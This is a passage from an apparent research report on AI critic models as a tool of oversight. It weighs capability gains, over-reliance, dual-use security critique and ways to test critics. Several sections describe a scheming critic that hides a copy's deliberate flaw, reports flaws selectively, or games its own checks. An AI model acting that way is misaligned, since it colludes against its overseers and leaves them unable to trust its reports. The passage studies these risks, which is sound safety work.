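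This suggests that outsiders would add little by building another reviewer for ordinary code. They could probably make more difference by creating a large collection of research arguments whose flaws experts have identified. Such a collection has less commercial value and could take years to assemble. A commercial developer may still want it, since it could also help build an AI that does research, but safety researchers can influence when the data exists and which errors it covers.

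### Critics that speed up generation

Some AI safety researchers argue that safety work should avoid advancing general capabilities, because faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems. Developing critique can conflict with this aim, because training a model to judge answers also tends to improve its own answers, and a critic's verdicts can be used as a reward to train another model.

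Others reply that banning every safety method with commercial value would rule out most of the practical ones in exchange for only a small delay. Better generation can also help oversight directly. As the last row of the table shows, a generator that makes half as many errors per change can offset most of the harm from doubling its output. A gain in capabilities is therefore not a decisive objection by itself and has to be weighed against the benefits to safety.

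McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which is meant to improve a human judge, from self-correction, which is meant to improve the model. The distinction is useful for choosing experiments, but a developer can later use the same critic for either purpose.

A developer who wants to keep the balance in favour of oversight can keep some critics out of training. A practical reason for doing so comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who argue that a check used in training and a reviewer used by people need different designs. The training check can use extra information about the task, while the reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted from incomplete instructions. They warn that a generator trained too hard against a single reviewer may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that frustrate its users.

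Keeping a critic in reserve, out of the generator's training, should also keep it useful for longer. It is more likely to find errors that the training critic missed, though less so if both critics come from the same model. But the generator loses a reward that might have improved it, and competition will make some companies unwilling to accept that.

### What a critic leaves unsaid

A critic can help people only with flaws that it reports. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't address cases where a model can't put the problem into words. They say this may be a core difficulty of alignment and cite a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. If the flaws that models can explain are mostly minor and the dangerous ones are hard to express, better critique could make people more confident without making them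 much safer.

Developers can reduce this danger by using a discriminator alongside the critic. When the discriminator gives an answer a very low score but the critic produces no valid objection, the disagreement is a reason to examine the answer more closely, for example by running more tests or having an expert work through the problem without assistance. This takes time and works only if the discriminator detects the flaw, but it means people can use critique before the critic can explain every flaw.

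A critic built from the generator may also share its aims. Carlsmith compares this to checking an employee's code. A review that catches innocent mistakes may not catch a bug the employee is trying to hide, so the reviewer also needs evidence about whether the employee is trustworthy. If a scheming model reviews work by a copy of itself, it might recognise a deliberate flaw and say nothing. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch closely for whether their model learns to "subtly game or avoid its own checks", but they add that there is no clean way to measure this.

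The reply is that people can use such a critic without trusting it. If it points out a security hole and a test confirms it, the hole is real whatever the critic's motives. But if it reports no flaws, that is little evidence that there are none. A hostile critic could also report real flaws selectively, so that people reject good safety research and accept bad research whose flaw is harder to find. Reviewers therefore need to compare how thoroughly it criticises different kinds of work.

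Developers can test for some of this. Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI to sabotage experiments or hide weaknesses in code, then measuring how often the company's usual checks catch it. This could reveal that a critic reports flaws planted by another company's model but not those planted by its own company's model. It would not show how often a model would attempt sabotage unprompted, and a model told to cheat may do so differently from one that cheats on its own.

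### When people stop reading

People may come to treat a clean review as proof that the work is sound. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, although they report encouraging signs from their own company. The pressure to rely on the critic grows with the amount of work. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's output.

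In the worked example, reviewers read 85 changes a month that the critic did not object to, and catch fewer than two serious flaws. These reviews are worth keeping even though they catch so little, because they are the only way to find out what kinds of flaws the critic misses before something breaks. A company could keep them useful by planting some known flaws among the changes, which would also show whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

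Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter safeguard. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that work would stop until they could, and repeated failures would have wider consequences. The proposal draws on earlier evidence that people check automated systems more carefully when they feel accountable for the result. It is untested in AI companies, and companies racing each other have an obvious reason to resist it. But it would test whether people still understand the work, which a critic's own record can't show.

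These safeguards make over-reliance manageable, but they use up some of the time the critic saved. A company that adopts a critic to employ fewer reviewers is unlikely to spend the savings on checking the critic.

### Finding a security hole and exploiting it

The same critique that helps a developer repair a program can help an attacker break into it. McAleese and colleagues noted in 2024 that attackers with a program's source code could use a strong bug-finder to find vulnerabilities, but they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to significantly affect cyber-security.

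That judgment applies to a 2024 model, and it would be unsafe to assume it holds for 2026 models. Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, meaning the tests had become too easy to measure the limits of its abilities.

Cyber evaluations can also test whether a model can exploit flaws, though, whereas CriticGPT only pointed them out. Exploiting a flaw takes additional steps and skills, so a model could become much better at it without improving as a critic, or become an excellent critic and still fail to carry out an attack. The two skills do overlap, because the most convincing way to show that a flaw is real is to demonstrate an attack in a safe environment. That demonstration makes a security critique easiest for a supervisor to confirm, but also most useful to a criminal.

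Chan and colleagues say the key question for such dual-use abilities is whether defenders can use them before harmful uses spread. Suppose a program has ten security holes and each run of a critic has an independent 60% chance of finding each one. An attacker who runs the critic first can expect to find six. If the developer runs it first and repairs what it finds, the attacker can expect to find only 2.4, and if the developer does this three times first, fewer than one.

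Real runs are not independent, and the critic will miss some holes every time. An attacker with the same critic would miss them too, but one with a better critic might not. Repairs also take time to reach every user. A head start is therefore valuable only if defenders have the staff to fix what they find and can distribute the repairs. The attacker in this example also needs access to the code. Open-source software is a special case because both sides can read it.

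Restricting access is the most direct way to create a head start. For example, a developer could at first offer a strong security critic only to the maintainers of widely used software. This protects people until someone else offers similar abilities without the restriction. It also doesn't limit the developer's own use of the model, and Bodkin and colleagues note that recent incidents involved models that were not yet public.

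### Comparing four ways to develop critique

A developer with limited money and computing power has to decide what kind of critic to build and who will use it. The table compares four choices on the three conditions from the start of the report.

| Choice | Can critique improve separately from generation? | Does it help people oversee AI? | Does oversight gain more than generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
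| Critics that explain flaws to people | Partly shown | Yes, for summaries and some code | Plausible, if the critiques stay out of training |
| Critics used as training rewards | No, improving the generator is the aim | Indirectly, through fewer errors | Probably not |
| Security critics with restricted access | Unclear, but developers can control who uses them | Yes, if defenders can make repairs | Depends on the defenders' head start |
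| Critics of research arguments | Not yet known | Potentially a great deal | Possible, but untested |

Critics that explain flaws to people meet the conditions best on present evidence. They have helped people find deliberate flaws in summaries and bugs in real code, and training made CriticGPT better at finding bugs than ordinary models of its size. But nobody has shown that these critics improved while their ability to generate stayed the same, and critiques did not significantly help contractors judge very hard programming problems.

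Whether such critics meet the third condition depends more on how developers use them than on the technology. If a company gives its reviewers a critic and limits output to what they can review, fewer serious flaws should get through. But if it trains the next generator on the critiques and doubles its output, the advantage could disappear, as it did in the worked example.

Critics used as training rewards have better experimental support, but the experiments mainly show that generators improve. The strongest safety reason to use them is that a reward that detects flaws should be better than one that overlooks them. This makes them reasonable to use on a model the developer was going to train anyway, but using them this way does not develop critique before generation.

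Restricted security critics could prevent much harm, especially if defenders receive them first and get help with repairs. They address a different risk from the other critics, because a program with no security holes may still do something its developers would not want. Extra effort may be best used to help the maintainers of widely used software fix the holes these critics find, since a list of holes that nobody has time to fix is mainly useful to attackers.

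The evidence is weakest for critique of research arguments, but its potential benefit may be the largest. Companies have less reason to develop it early than to develop critique of code, and it would help with judgments that the safety of later models may depend on. But a research argument often has no unit tests, answer key or other independent check that a critic could learn from. A critic could also learn to raise objections that sound sophisticated but don't matter, and experts might find these hard to recognise.

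Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to find out. Researchers could give non-experts a task that experts can already judge, and measure whether an AI assistant brings their verdicts closer to the experts'. They could use completed research projects whose outcomes are known but which the model hasn't seen. Or one team could hide errors in a collection of papers and another could try to catch them with AI assistance. This resembles how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, except that some of the planted errors should lie in what several papers jointly assume, so that a critic reading each paper alone would not find them.
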